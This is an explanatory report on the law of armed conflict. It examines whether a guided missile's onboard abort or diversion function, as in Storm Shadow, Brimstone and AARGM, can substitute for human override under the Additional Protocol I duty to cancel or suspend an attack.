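# Autonomous diversion of missiles in flight as a substitute for human override under the law of targeting

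## What it means to stop a missile after launch

A guided missile or bomb can change course after launch. Engineers gave weapons this ability to make them more accurate, but it also lets an attacker call off a strike that has already begun. The US military uses the term "post-launch abort" for deliberately making a guided munition miss its target after release. Usually a person does this while watching a video feed, but some missiles carry a computer that does it without human approval when the missile's sensor does not find what it was programmed to find. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, limits what the parties to a war may attack and how, and it obliges them to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the attack would be unlawful. This report examines whether the computer's decision can replace the human judgement that this law expects.

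For most of the history of war, nobody could stop a projectile after launch. Scharre and Horowitz (2015) point out in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that projectiles have been "fire and forget" since the sling and the stone, and that people could redirect or abort one in flight only once there were guided weapons with communications links.

Suppose an air force has fired a missile at a building that houses an enemy headquarters. The planners looked at the site beforehand and saw no civilians. Thirty seconds before impact, several civilians walk up to the door.

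A missile may be impossible to stop after launch. Crews normally program the impact point of a GPS-guided weapon before release, and many such weapons cannot take new instructions afterwards. In other cases, an operator who sees civilians on a drone's video feed can steer the missile into an empty field, a manoeuvre that aircrews call a shift cold. The operator needs a steerable weapon, a clear picture and the authority to decide, all within the time left. According to the legal forum Just Security, flight times for the weapons concerned range from under 30 seconds to over a minute.

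The remaining possibility is an onboard abort, in which the missile's own computer abandons the strike, as the British-French cruise missile Storm Shadow can do when it fails to confirm its target. The missile may then fly to a crash point that planners chose before launch. Steering a missile to another point of impact is a diversion, whether a person or a computer decides it. Human override is a person's power to stop or redirect the missile.

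The missile's computer compares what the seeker, the sensor in the missile's nose, picks up with a stored description of the target. If civilians arrive at the target building after launch, the building still matches that description, so the computer will continue the attack unless its designers also gave it a way to detect people and a rule for what to do about them.

### The rules of targeting

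The main rules are in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), usually called Additional Protocol I. Article 48 sets out the basic rule, distinction, which requires the parties to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it meets two tests. By its nature, location, purpose or use it must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank meets these tests more or less permanently, but a hotel does so only while, for example, troops are sleeping in it, so a building can in principle cease to be a lawful target while the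 missile is in the air.

The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) covers civilians near a lawful target. It forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian death, injury or damage "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The Protocol sets no ratio, and the attacker has to forecast both the harm and the advantage before the attack. The civilians at the door raise the expected harm, but whether the strike has become unlawful also depends on the military advantage expected from destroying the headquarters.

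Article 57, on precautions in attack, sets out what people must do to comply with these prohibitions. Attackers must take constant care to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and refrain from launching a disproportionate attack. The duty to cancel or suspend an attack, in Article 57(2)(b), extends this protection of civilians beyond launch.

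Much of this depends on the word "feasible", which Article 57 does not define. The article requires planners to do "everything feasible" to verify a target and to take "all feasible precautions" in choosing weapons and tactics. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes this body of law, takes its definition from weapons treaties of 1980 and 1996. Its October 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, defines feasible as practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. An article on the ICRC's blog (ICRC, 2021) describes the final text of Article 57 as a balance between competing military and humanitarian considerations, most visible in the word "feasible". In practice, what is feasible depends on the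 situation and the equipment. A crew with a clear picture and a steerable missile can feasibly redirect it unless the link is jammed.

Under the law, attackers are also judged on what they could assess beforehand. The ICRC's online casebook explains that the lawfulness of an attack does not depend on its results. A strike that kills civilians whose presence nobody could have foreseen may be lawful, but aiming at civilians is unlawful even if the strike misses. A death count alone therefore cannot show whether people or computers complied with the law.

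Protocol I binds only the states that join it, and several military powers have not. According to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified it by June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed in 1977 but never ratified, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed. These states are still bound by customary international law, the rules that arise from general practice that states follow as law. In *Precautions in Attack*, a chapter of the ICRC's study of that practice, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012) conclude that the general duty to take precautions is customary. The full study also lists distinction (Rules 1 and 7), proportionality (Rule 14) and the duty to cancel or suspend an attack (Rule 19) as customary. If the study is right, every rule described above also binds states outside the treaty.

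Most states and specialists accept that, according to Just Security. The American position on the details of Article 57 is less clear, but the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* accepts a duty to take feasible precautions and gives cancelling or suspending an attack in response to new information as an example.

### Three kinds of weapon

The scope for changing a decision after launch depends on the weapon. Some weapons, such as GPS-guided bombs and cruise missiles that compare the ground beneath them with an onboard map, fly to a fixed target that a person chose before launch. Cruise missiles can be in the air for several hours, and Scharre and Horowitz note that the people who launched one may have no live view of the target just before impact. They have to decide at launch, based on the nature of the target and a general idea of who is likely to be near it. However, the Block IV version of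 the American Tomahawk has a communications link that allows retargeting in flight. Onboard abort is mainly of interest for this group, where the gap between the decision and the explosion is long and a seeker can observe the target just before impact.

Other weapons need an operator to guide them all the way to the target, by holding a laser spot on it or sending commands down a wire. The operator can move the point of impact until the last seconds. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, which the think tank CNAS (2023) has published with annotations, lists munitions that an operator guides by hand as a separate category, alongside unguided munitions.

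Some weapons find their own targets. The Israeli Harpy flies a search pattern over a wide area and dives into an enemy radar when it finds one. Whoever launches it knows what kind of target it will hit, but not which one.

Homing missiles fall between the fixed-target weapons and the Harpy. A pilot fires at a particular aircraft, but the missile's seeker may switch on only later and lock on to whatever fits its parameters. Scharre and Horowitz still count this as a weapon with a human-chosen target, because the seeker covers a narrow area for a short time and crews fire only when the intended target should be the only one in view. Their oldest example is the German *Zaunkönig* torpedo of the Second World War, which ran straight for 400 metres towards a ship its crew had chosen before it began listening for propellers. Such weapons stay on the chosen target partly because of their engineering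 and partly because of how crews use them.

The ICRC defines autonomous weapons in much the same way, as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention after activation. Sensor readings trigger the strike when they fit a generalised "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle, so the user does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, when or where. The ICRC expressly excludes weapons that are autonomous only in other functions, "for instance in navigation or in 'locking on' to pre-defined targets".

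Many missiles with an onboard abort therefore fall outside the definition, because a person chose the building and the computer only navigates to it, checks it, and sometimes aborts. Proposals to ban or restrict autonomous weapons may not cover such missiles, but Article 57 does, since it governs attacks with any weapon. The boundary is not firm, though, because missiles with the same software and the same ability to abort can be used differently. A missile with a stored image of one building is clearly outside the definition, but one that searches a few streets for anything resembling a missile launcher looks much more like the Harpy.

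The Pentagon's definition of "autonomous weapons" is close to the ICRC's, but Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, still finds no agreement on what the term means.

### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of human control usually use different terms. As Scharre and Horowitz define them, a human is "in the loop" when the machine stops and waits for a person's input before continuing, "on the loop" when the machine acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene, and "out of the loop" when nobody can intervene.

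Labels such as "in the loop" and "out of the loop" mean little unless they refer to a specific task. A fire-and-forget missile has a human in the loop for choosing the target, and Scharre and Horowitz classify it that way, but the human is out of the loop for stopping the strike. An official can therefore truthfully say that a weapon keeps a human in the loop even when no one could divert it from civilians at the target.

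Horowitz (2025), who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive on autonomy in 2023, makes a related complaint in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. He argues that the phrase "human in the loop" falsely implies continuous human oversight, which even existing conventional weapons lack. He gives the example of a future air-to-air missile that uses AI to find its target where communications are down. A commander authorises force and an operator launches the missile, after which nobody can overrule it, much as with today's radar-guided missiles. Horowitz considers the human judgement exercised before launch real and sufficient. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and does not mention a human in the loop. DiNapoli (2026), who favours meaningful human control, also thinks in *The End of the Loop* that the loop concept has outlived its usefulness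 as systems have grown more complex.

American policy is changing while the terms are still disputed. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story from June 2026, reports on a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April without announcing it. The doctrine describes an expected shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. A Spanish version of the story, Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, mentions a presidential memorandum from early June that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, so the 2023 wording may change.

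### Adding a computer or replacing a person

Whether a computer's ability to abort a strike may supplement human override is a separate question from whether it may replace that override.

Suppose the missile in the example has both a link to an operator and a computer, and either can abort the strike. A missed abort, in which a strike goes ahead when it should have stopped, then happens only if both fail. False aborts, in which a lawful strike is stopped by mistake, become more common because either the operator or the computer can make that mistake. The reduction in missed aborts is also smaller if the operator watches less carefully because the computer is there. If the computer replaces the operator, nobody corrects its failures to stop unlawful strikes, and the case for replacing the operator depends on how well the operator would have done.

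The computer can replace human override in two ways. An enemy may jam the link, leaving the computer as the only means of stopping the missile, or an air force may buy a missile without a link because the computer seems good enough. In the first case, having the computer is better than having nothing, provided that it does not crash the missile somewhere worse. In the second, the air force has given up a precaution it could have had. The ICRC holds that a built-in technical feature does not by itself satisfy the duty to take all feasible precautions, and that using an autonomous weapon cannot excuse omitting precautions that another available weapon would have allowed. It wrote this about autonomous weapons as it defines them, but the duty to take feasible precautions when choosing weapons applies to other missiles as well.

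Lawyers have so far accepted autonomous functions that supplement human judgment much more readily than ones that replace it. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) reports on a workshop that the research institute SIPRI held with 27 legal experts in November 2022. All of them agreed that autonomous weapons are "additive to, but not a substitute for" humans in decisions to use force. Most, perhaps all, also agreed that engineers might be able to encode doubt about whether a target is civilian, but only as a fail-safe on top of a human evaluation. An onboard abort is close to such a fail-safe, but the workshop is only modest evidence here because the experts were discussing decisions to use force, and an onboard abort withholds force.

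Some governments leave more room for autonomous diversion to replace human override. According to Bruun and colleagues, the United States and the United Kingdom hold that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions do not prohibit heavy reliance on autonomous functions, so long as decisions reflect human agency and people remain accountable. On this view, people can exercise their judgement well before the weapon engages its target, if technology and circumstances allow. Some states go further and say that the law does not necessarily require people to stay in control until impact. On that reading, planners who chose the building, the crash point and the conditions for aborting may already have exercised the judgement the law requires, before the civilians approached the building.

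## When the law requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended

Under Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the attack may be expected to cause excessive civilian harm. Article 57(2)(a), on verifying targets and choosing weapons, binds "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but Article 57(2)(b) does not specify who must cancel or suspend the attack, or to whom the problem must become apparent. These omissions matter little while a pilot is looking at the target with the bomb still on the aircraft, but they become important once a missile is in the air and only its seeker has a view of the target.

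HPCR's *Manual on International Law Applicable to Air and Missile Warfare* (2009) repeats the duty in Rule 35. Experts convened by HPCR, a Harvard research programme, adopted it by consensus. The manual is not binding, as Melzer and Boothby explain in *Law of Air and Missile Warfare*, a Swiss defence department course manual, but the HPCR experts believed that its rules reflect custom and so apply to every state. In *Active and Passive Precautions in Air and Missile Warfare* (2014), Sassòli, who was one of those experts, and Quintin criticise how much influence experts from countries with major air forces had on the HPCR manual. They describe its rules on protecting civilians on the ground as the least that everyone in the group could accept. If they are right, Rule 35 is good evidence of the law, because even the experts with most reason to resist it agreed to it.

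The exact customary wording is less certain. The scope and phrasing of the customary rule on precautions are still in dispute, according to a speaker who disclaimed any official Israeli view in a talk published by IIHL (2021), a humanitarian law institute in Sanremo. The ICRC's version requires parties to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend an attack, a qualification that neither the treaty nor Rule 35 contains. The Pentagon's manual likewise treats cancelling as one of the feasible precautions, although a US Air Force pamphlet had reproduced the exact wording of Article 57(2)(b) in 1976, a year before states adopted the Protocol. Adding "feasible" probably changes little, since nobody can have a duty to stop an attack they have no means of stopping.

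### The three grounds

The enemy headquarters that the missile is flying towards is no longer a military objective if the staff have moved out and displaced families have moved in. If the enemy has turned it into a hospital, it has special protection, as do cultural property, civil defence buildings and some other places. HPCR words this ground for cancelling or suspending an attack more carefully than the treaty does. It applies if the target "is and remains" entitled to special protection, because the enemy can forfeit that protection by misusing the place.

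The civilians at the door come under the third ground, proportionality, because they raise the expected harm. A strike that was proportionate at launch may also become disproportionate because its expected military advantage has fallen, even if no new civilians have appeared. For example, if the planners wanted to kill a general who has since driven away, destroying the building now offers less advantage.

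Planners must choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm, but Article 57(2)(b) does not make avoidable harm a reason to stop an attack. Suppose three civilians walk up to a headquarters so important that their deaths would not be excessive, and the operator could divert the missile and fire another in ten minutes. Article 57(2)(b) allows the strike to go ahead, but the general duty in Article 57(1) to take constant care to spare civilians may forbid it. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, argues that Article 57(1) has legal force of its own, although lawyers sometimes treat it as a preamble. The HPCR experts moved slightly in the same direction when, according to Sassòli and Quintin, they accepted that an air force with control of the skies ought, in rare cases, to delay shooting down an aircraft over a densely populated area.

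Cancelling ends an attack, while suspending leaves the attacker free to resume it. A bomber crew can easily do either. Early in the Second World War, and again in Vietnam, aircrews had orders to bring their bombs back if they could not positively identify the target. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition crews over populated areas had orders not to release weapons without positive identification. A missile in flight cannot return to base, and its attack can be suspended only if it can circle or take a longer route. Most missiles can do neither, so the attacker can only cancel, by making the warhead miss or fail to explode. Article 57 does not mention diversion, and whether sending the warhead to a different place is a new attack is a separate question.

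### Whether the duty continues after launch

Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, appears to end the duty at launch. Until then, an attacker must keep applying the law and cancel the attack if circumstances change. Jensen adds that some attacks, such as firing a missile or a field gun, cannot be cancelled once triggered. In support, Jensen quotes a 2015 primer by Horowitz and Scharre, who wrote that the essence of a projectile weapon is "the inability to suspend and abort the attack after launch".

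That describes rocks and shells well, but it is not a legal argument, and Horowitz and Scharre themselves noted elsewhere in the same year that guided weapons with communications links are an exception. Failing to recall a shell is not unlawful, because recalling one is impossible. This does not show that an operator who can still steer a missile has no duty to do so.

The ICRC takes the opposite view, that attackers must collect and analyse information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. Sassòli and Quintin also say the duty to cancel arises while an attack is in progress. Citing William Boothby's *The Law of Targeting*, they note that some Tomahawk cruise missiles fly for about 100 minutes, and that how the rule applies to such a missile depends on whether its design allows it to be aborted or diverted. The design would not affect how the rule applies if the duty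 ended at launch.

The wording of Article 57 gives this view some support. Article 57(2)(a)(iii) requires planners to refrain from deciding to "launch" a disproportionate attack, whereas the duty to cancel or suspend applies to an "attack". The Protocol defines an attack as an act of violence, and the violence of a missile strike is not over until impact. The argument is not conclusive, since a duty that ended at launch would still apply between the decision and the launch. State practice does not settle the matter either. The orders to aircrews that Sassòli and Quintin cite all concern weapons not yet released. They also mention the American bombing of a hospital in Grenada in 1983, after which the United States said that its pilots could not have identified the building as a hospital. Sassòli and Quintin read this as an implicit admission that the pilots would have had to break off had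 they known, but it may only have been an excuse. The case for a duty after launch therefore rests mainly on the text and on expert opinion, but it is still stronger than the case against.

If nobody can stop a missile in flight, the duty to cancel has no practical effect after launch, and everything depends on the decisions made before it. Quéguiner says that attackers must update their information if time has passed between the decision and the attack. Even if they update it at launch, it will be 100 minutes old at impact after a 100-minute flight. Planners can sometimes allow for this by choosing when to strike. Human Rights Watch reported that NATO killed civilians when it bombed a bridge at Varvarin in Serbia at midday in 1999, and that its pilots were afterwards ordered not to attack bridges in daylight, at weekends, on market days or on holidays. If planners cannot reasonably forecast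 who will be at the target, they may have to choose another weapon or give up the strike.

If the missile can be stopped, the attacker has to keep gathering information where feasible and act on it. The ICRC adds that instructions issued before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own, and cites the continuing duty to cancel as proof. An onboard abort follows instructions written before launch, so on the ICRC's view, planners who could also have an operator follow the missile must do more than program the conditions for aborting. An onboard abort differs from an ordinary order because it responds to sensor data from the last seconds of the flight, but it can also fail. In the 1991 Gulf War, the British air commander twice vetoed targets because a malfunctioning weapon could have caused severe civilian harm. Planners who count on an abort function should likewise allow for its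 failure.

States have also disagreed about how far down the ranks the duty goes. Switzerland entered a reservation that Article 57(2) binds only commanders at battalion or group level and above, but withdrew it in 2005. The United Kingdom declared that the duty to cancel applies only to people with "the authority and the practical possibility" to do so. Sassòli and Quintin find the condition of practical possibility obvious, but they reject any limit based on rank. Someone who knows that an attack is unlawful and can stop it must do so, or they commit a deliberate violation. This matters for a drone operator who can steer the missile away but whose orders reserve that decision for a superior. Under the British declaration, a state could narrow the duty by withholding authority from its operators. Sassòli and Quintin's reading prevents this and better fits the rule, which does not mention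 authority.

The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol addresses a similar worry about junior officers in discussing "those who plan or decide". In the passage Jensen quotes, it acknowledges that the provision could burden subordinates with decisions that belong higher up, but notes that most delegations wanted one rule that also covered close combat. It concludes that the high command must train its personnel well enough for even low-ranking soldiers to act correctly. Teaching operators when to divert a missile would be part of that training.

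### What "apparent" means, and to whom

At the conference that drafted the Protocol, Brazil wanted to replace "if it becomes apparent" with "if they perceive". It was told that "apparent" meant the same as "evident", and later said that it understood the word to mean "becoming aware" and "realizing". Sassòli and Quintin draw on this exchange to argue that the duty to cancel arises only when the attacker becomes fully aware that the attack is unlawful. They place carelessness under the duty to verify the target instead. They use this reading to answer critics who feared that every pilot would have to make a separate proportionality assessment, which would make coordinated operations impossible. On their reading, a pilot need not repeat the assessment but may not continue an attack that he or she realises is unlawful.

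On this reading, the law allows more doubt after launch than before it. The 1987 commentary says that planners must seek more information even when there is only slight doubt about a target, although several authors think that too strict. Article 52(3) also presumes, in case of doubt, that a house or a school is not in military use. Suppose a blurred picture suggests, but does not clearly show, that a family has returned to a house where troops had been sleeping. Before launch, the planners would have to look again. Once the missile is in the air, Article 57(2)(b) read strictly does not require anyone to stop it, because it is not yet apparent that the strike is unlawful. HPCR's Rule 12 narrows this difference by permitting an attack on a normally civilian building only on reasonable grounds to believe that the building "has become and remains" a military objective. If a picture removes those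 grounds during the flight, the strike's unlawfulness is arguably apparent.

All this assumes that someone could become aware. Jensen uses an example from the scholar Merel Ekelhof, in which an F-16 pilot attacks in weather too poor to see the target. The pilot relies on the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the weapon's guidance, and does not gather intelligence or carry out a legal analysis. Very little about the target can become apparent to the pilot. If a missile has no data link, nobody learns anything from it after launch.

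Suppose a bus full of passengers stops outside the headquarters, and the harm to them would be excessive. The seeker detects the bus, but the software checks only the building, and the missile sends no data back. The bus is therefore not apparent to anyone, and there is no breach of the duty to cancel. Any fault lies in the planning. Quéguiner holds that attackers need not own sophisticated reconnaissance equipment, but must use the most effective means reasonably available to them before an attack. If a drone was free to watch the street, or a missile with a data link was available, the planners would need to explain why they did not use it.

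The case is different if the software identifies the object as a bus but the missile has no abort function. One could argue that the bus has become apparent to the attacking side, because the attacker's own equipment has identified it. But nobody can act on the information, and the British declaration and Sassòli and Quintin both limit the duty to cases where it is practically possible to cancel or suspend the attack. This design is harder to defend than that of a missile that cannot detect buses at all, because the software already does the difficult part, which is recognising the danger.

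In the last version, an operator has a clear picture of the bus and a steerable missile, but is looking at another screen. Sassòli and Quintin would find no breach of the duty to cancel, because the operator is not aware of the bus, and would treat the case as a failure to verify. The duty to verify fits awkwardly, because it binds those who plan or decide upon an attack, and Quéguiner places it at that stage, whereas this operator may only have been told to guide the missile. The duty of constant care fits better. HPCR's Rule 34 extends it to everyone involved in planning, ordering or executing an air or missile operation, and the ICRC's call for information during the attack also supports applying it at this stage. A commander who gave one operator too many missiles to watch could be at fault too. Sassòli and Quintin also hold that states are responsible for their agents' negligence as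 well as for deliberate violations, so a claim against the state would not depend on proving what the operator saw.

If only a person's awareness counts, the duty to cancel arises less often when computers replace operators. An air force whose operators watch video feeds will sometimes have to abandon a strike under Article 57(2)(b), but one whose missiles have no link to an operator will never have to do so after launch, whatever the missiles' seekers detect. An air force could even avoid the duty by making sure that nobody watches. Sassòli and Quintin's account of the duty to verify partly answers this problem. They argue that attackers who do not do everything feasible to check a target have deliberately made themselves unable to distinguish military objectives from civilians and civilian objects.

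Another answer is that a fact becomes apparent to the attacker when the missile's computer identifies it. The Protocol's text allows this reading, because it omits Brazil's "they perceive" and does not specify who must notice. Suppose the software identifies the bus and could abort, but continues the attack because the planners set the threshold for aborting too high. On this second reading, the missed abort itself breaches the duty to cancel, whereas on Sassòli and Quintin's reading, the only issue is whether the planners were careless. The choice between the two readings depends partly on whether Article 57 addresses only humans.

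### Whether a state must fit or use an abort function

Article 57 does not specify what equipment states must buy. The closest guidance concerns precision weapons. Under HPCR's Rule 8, there is no specific obligation to use them, but in some situations an attacker cannot avoid an indiscriminate attack, or meet the duty to minimise civilian harm, without them. Some authors and campaign groups go further and claim there is a duty to use precision weapons in cities. Some technologically advanced states reject any duty to acquire such weapons, and are even more opposed to a duty to use the ones they have.

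Sassòli and Quintin side with HPCR in holding that no state has to acquire modern technology, but that a state that has it must take it into account when choosing a weapon for a particular attack. They quote the British military manual, which says that precision weapons have not made unguided bombs unlawful but have changed the standards for choosing between munitions. Applied to abort functions, this means that an air force need not own missiles that can be aborted. If it does own them, it needs a reason for firing a missile that cannot be aborted into a street where civilians may appear.

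Sassòli and Quintin would not accept cost as a reason to use a missile that cannot abort when one that can is available, but they would accept scarcity. An air force with 20 missiles that can abort and 200 that cannot may save the 20 for the most important targets or for attacks that put civilians at most risk. Otherwise, they argue, a state with a few advanced weapons would have to buy more, while a state with none would not have to buy any.

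False aborts may also justify switching off an abort function, since military considerations count towards feasibility. If the function wrongly stopped one lawful strike in five, an air force would need, on average, 25 missiles to hit 20 targets. Its planners could reasonably switch the function off when attacking a radar station in an empty desert, but they would struggle to justify doing so for a headquarters in a city centre.

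What counts as feasible also changes with experience. A failed precaution does not make a past attack unlawful, but Sassòli and Quintin argue that it may oblige the attacker to change its practice. They cite the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which faulted Eritrea for not acting to prevent a repeat after an attack missed its planned targets. A state whose missiles repeatedly hit civilians who arrived after launch would find it harder each time to explain choosing a missile that could not be stopped.

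Jensen and the ICRC both ask for more from autonomous weapons. Jensen says the law requires every such weapon to be able to cancel or suspend an attack based on evidence it receives from outside or develops itself. Jensen also treats this as partly a matter of design, which states should test when they review a new weapon. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the view that the duty to cancel ends at launch. The two are consistent if an autonomous weapon launches its attack only when it engages a particular target. A Harpy searching for radars would then still have to be able to cancel or suspend its attack, while a missile fired at one building would already have begun its attack when it left the aircraft.

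The ICRC wants the user of an autonomous weapon to be able to monitor the situation and deactivate the weapon in time. If the weapon does not allow this, the ICRC wants it to have a mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its military purpose. Those mechanisms would not necessarily save the passengers on the bus, because a missile approaching a headquarters is still serving its purpose. The ICRC derives these requirements from existing law but also wants them in a new treaty, since states disagree about what existing law requires. Jensen would let a weapon meet the requirement to cancel an attack with no operator involved, if its own sensors and software were good enough.

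## How a missile's own computer aborts or diverts

An onboard abort can protect civilians only if the missile's computer checks something that affects their safety, and does so early enough to act on the result. The best-known missile with an onboard abort is Storm Shadow, which the French call SCALP. Aircraft launch the 1,300 kg missile at bunkers, bridges and other fixed targets. The manufacturer's datasheet, MBDA's *Storm Shadow/SCALP* (2019), gives its range as more than 250 km. At a cruising speed of about 270 metres per second, it would cover 250 km in a little over 15 minutes.

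### From launch to the final dive

Keith Morey, then a manager at the British defence ministry's procurement agency, described the flight in the ministry's contracts bulletin of February 2005, available from BiP Solutions. Planners load the target details into the missile's main computer before the aircraft takes off. After release, the missile unfolds its wings and flies low towards the target, navigating by GPS and by terrain matching, in which the computer compares the shape of the ground below with a stored map. CSIS's *SCALP EG / Storm Shadow / SCALP Naval / Black Shaheen / APACHE AP*, an entry in the Washington think tank's missile database, also lists inertial navigation, which works out the missile's position from its movements, without an outside signal.

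For most of the flight, the missile has no view of its target. Near the end, it climbs and drops its nose cone to expose its seeker, an infrared camera. The computer compares the camera's view of the target area with stored imagery, then repeats the comparison during the dive with more detailed imagery to place the impact precisely. If the computer finds the target, the missile strikes it.

The manufacturer, MBDA, confirms the matching and says it helps the missile hit precisely and keep collateral damage low. Neither MBDA nor Morey says what happens when the match fails. UK Defence Journal, a British news site, reports that the missile then diverts to a crash point, and that nobody can redirect it after launch. The claim about the crash point appears to go back to a 2006 article in the RAF's magazine, so it probably has some official basis, but MBDA's datasheet does not confirm it.

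Some accounts add that Storm Shadow flies to the crash point only if the risk of collateral damage is high. If so, planners presumably make that choice for each mission. They might let the missile continue on navigation alone to a bunker in the desert, but not to one in a city.

The evidence that nobody can redirect Storm Shadow is stronger. FlightGlobal's *MBDA looking at improvements including battle damage assessment capability* reports that after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, MBDA wanted to add a data link to send the seeker's images back to the aircraft. MBDA thought a two-way version could later allow retargeting in flight, so the missile evidently had no such link at the time. The website Think Defence reports that France funded a €15 million programme to demonstrate the one-way link and left the two-way version to later studies. A £146 million refurbishment contract in 2017 covered the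 engine, the navigation system and like-for-like replacement of parts such as cables and seals, but the published list does not include a two-way link. UK Defence Journal mentions a recent upgrade that reports damage back to the aircraft, but a crew cannot steer the missile over a link that only sends data to the aircraft.

### How the software scores a match

MBDA does not publish its matching method, but a textbook technique called normalised cross-correlation shows how one can work. The computer lays the stored picture over part of the seeker's image and calculates how well the light and dark patches coincide:

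r = Σ(s − s̄)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(s − s̄)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

Here s is the brightness of a pixel in the seeker's image, p is the brightness of the corresponding pixel in the stored picture, and s̄ and p̄ are their averages. The sums run over all pixels. The score r is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 for unrelated pictures. The computer tries many positions and keeps the one with the highest score. Because the formula removes differences in average brightness and contrast, a building that is uniformly warmer than expected can still score well.

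Engineers or planners also set a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, a best score of 0.9 leads to a strike and a best score of 0.6 to an abort. A higher threshold makes the missile less likely to hit the wrong building but causes more false aborts, and only testing can show how many. A careful designer would also require, for example, that the match lie close to where the navigation system expects the target, or that no neighbouring building score almost as well. Newer recognition software may use neural networks instead of correlation, but it usually still compares a score with a threshold.

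A missile in the right place can still get a low match score because of smoke, snow, earlier bomb damage or enemy countermeasures. The War Zone's *Crashed Storm Shadow Missile Falls Into Russian Hands (Updated)* suggests that paint designed to reduce a ship's heat signature could disrupt the match and prevent an attack, though it is unclear how well this would work. If it worked reliably, an enemy could use it to send many missiles to their crash points.

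Matching can tolerate some changes, though. Morey reports that in 2003 two Storm Shadows, fired from aircraft on different approach angles, entered the same command bunker through the same hole. The damage from the first evidently did not stop the second from finding its target.

### Why a crowded building still matches

Civilians who arrive during the flight barely change the score. Suppose the stored picture of the enemy headquarters is 200 pixels wide and 200 high, and ten people are standing at the door, each covering about 24 pixels. Together they change 240 of the 40,000 pixels, or 0.6 per cent. Even if each person is brighter than the wall behind by three standard deviations of the picture's brightness, an otherwise perfect score falls only from 1 to about 0.97. If the threshold is low enough to allow for a change in the weather, the strike would still go ahead.

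People inside the building have even less effect on the score, because infrared cameras cannot see through walls. The building would score much the same with two hundred displaced people sheltering inside as it did with only staff officers. Raising the threshold would not help, since the computer has found the right building.

People therefore have to look for civilians before launching Storm Shadow. In March 2021, RAF Typhoons fired the missile in combat for the first time, at caves in northern Iraq that Islamic State fighters were using. The Ministry of Defence said that a check of the area beforehand had found no sign of civilians at risk, according to Janes' *Typhoon fires Storm Shadow operationally for first time*.

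### What can trigger an abort

A missile's computer could abort a strike for four reasons: it cannot find the target, the target lies outside a permitted area, it detects a protected person or object, or it estimates that the strike would cause too much harm. Missiles in service already abort for the first two reasons. There is much less public evidence for the other two, so they are best treated as proposals.

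Some missiles abort an attack when they cannot find a target. Apart from Storm Shadow, the clearest example is Brimstone, a 50 kg British missile designed to destroy armoured vehicles. *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland, 2006) lists what crews can set before launch: the target's position, the distances at which the seeker starts and stops searching, a self-destruct distance and a mode of attack. Between the start and stop points, a radar sweeps the ground while software classifies what it detects. If the software finds no suitable vehicle, the missile flies on and destroys itself.

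Mulholland, who was an RAF squadron's weapons leader, reports that 21 of 22 missiles hit in trials. That is good evidence that Brimstone finds tanks, but it does not show how often the missile would correctly destroy itself if the search area contained only a bus. The question still matters because Brimstone can attack vehicles that the crew cannot see. Think Defence reports that by 19 October 2026 the Ministry of Defence had clearances in place to use Brimstone 3 on the RAF's Protector drone. Later versions also have laser guidance, which lets a person mark the target.

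Classification can keep the missile from hitting a bus instead of a tank. It does nothing for a bus parked beside the tank.

Sensor-fuzed munitions, which scan for vehicles as they fall, commonly destroy themselves if they find none. By contrast, AI-guided strike drones in Ukraine often use recognition software to stay on target after jamming has cut the operator's link.

**Target outside a permitted area.** Geographic limits matter most for missiles that home on radar signals, since these can end up far from where the crew meant them to go. In 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American HARM missile hit a house in Sofia, the capital of Bulgaria, which was not a party to the war. Aircrews using AARGM, an upgraded HARM, can define zones where the missile may land and zones it must avoid, according to NAVAIR, the US Navy's aviation command. A briefing published by NDIA,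 an American defence industry association, includes these zones among the rules-of-engagement settings that planners enter before the flight. According to Northrop Grumman's *AARGM Datasheet*, their purpose is to prevent collateral damage.

Brimstone's search limits have a similar effect, since the missile does not look for tanks or other targets beyond the stop-search point.

Of the checks already in use, geographic limits are the most useful for protecting civilians, because planners can draw an avoidance zone around a hospital. The missile needs only its own position and predicted impact point to apply the limit, and does not have to recognise the hospital. But the zone reflects what planners knew before take-off, so it does not cover a new clinic they had not heard about, or a bus that stops next to a radar where strikes are allowed.

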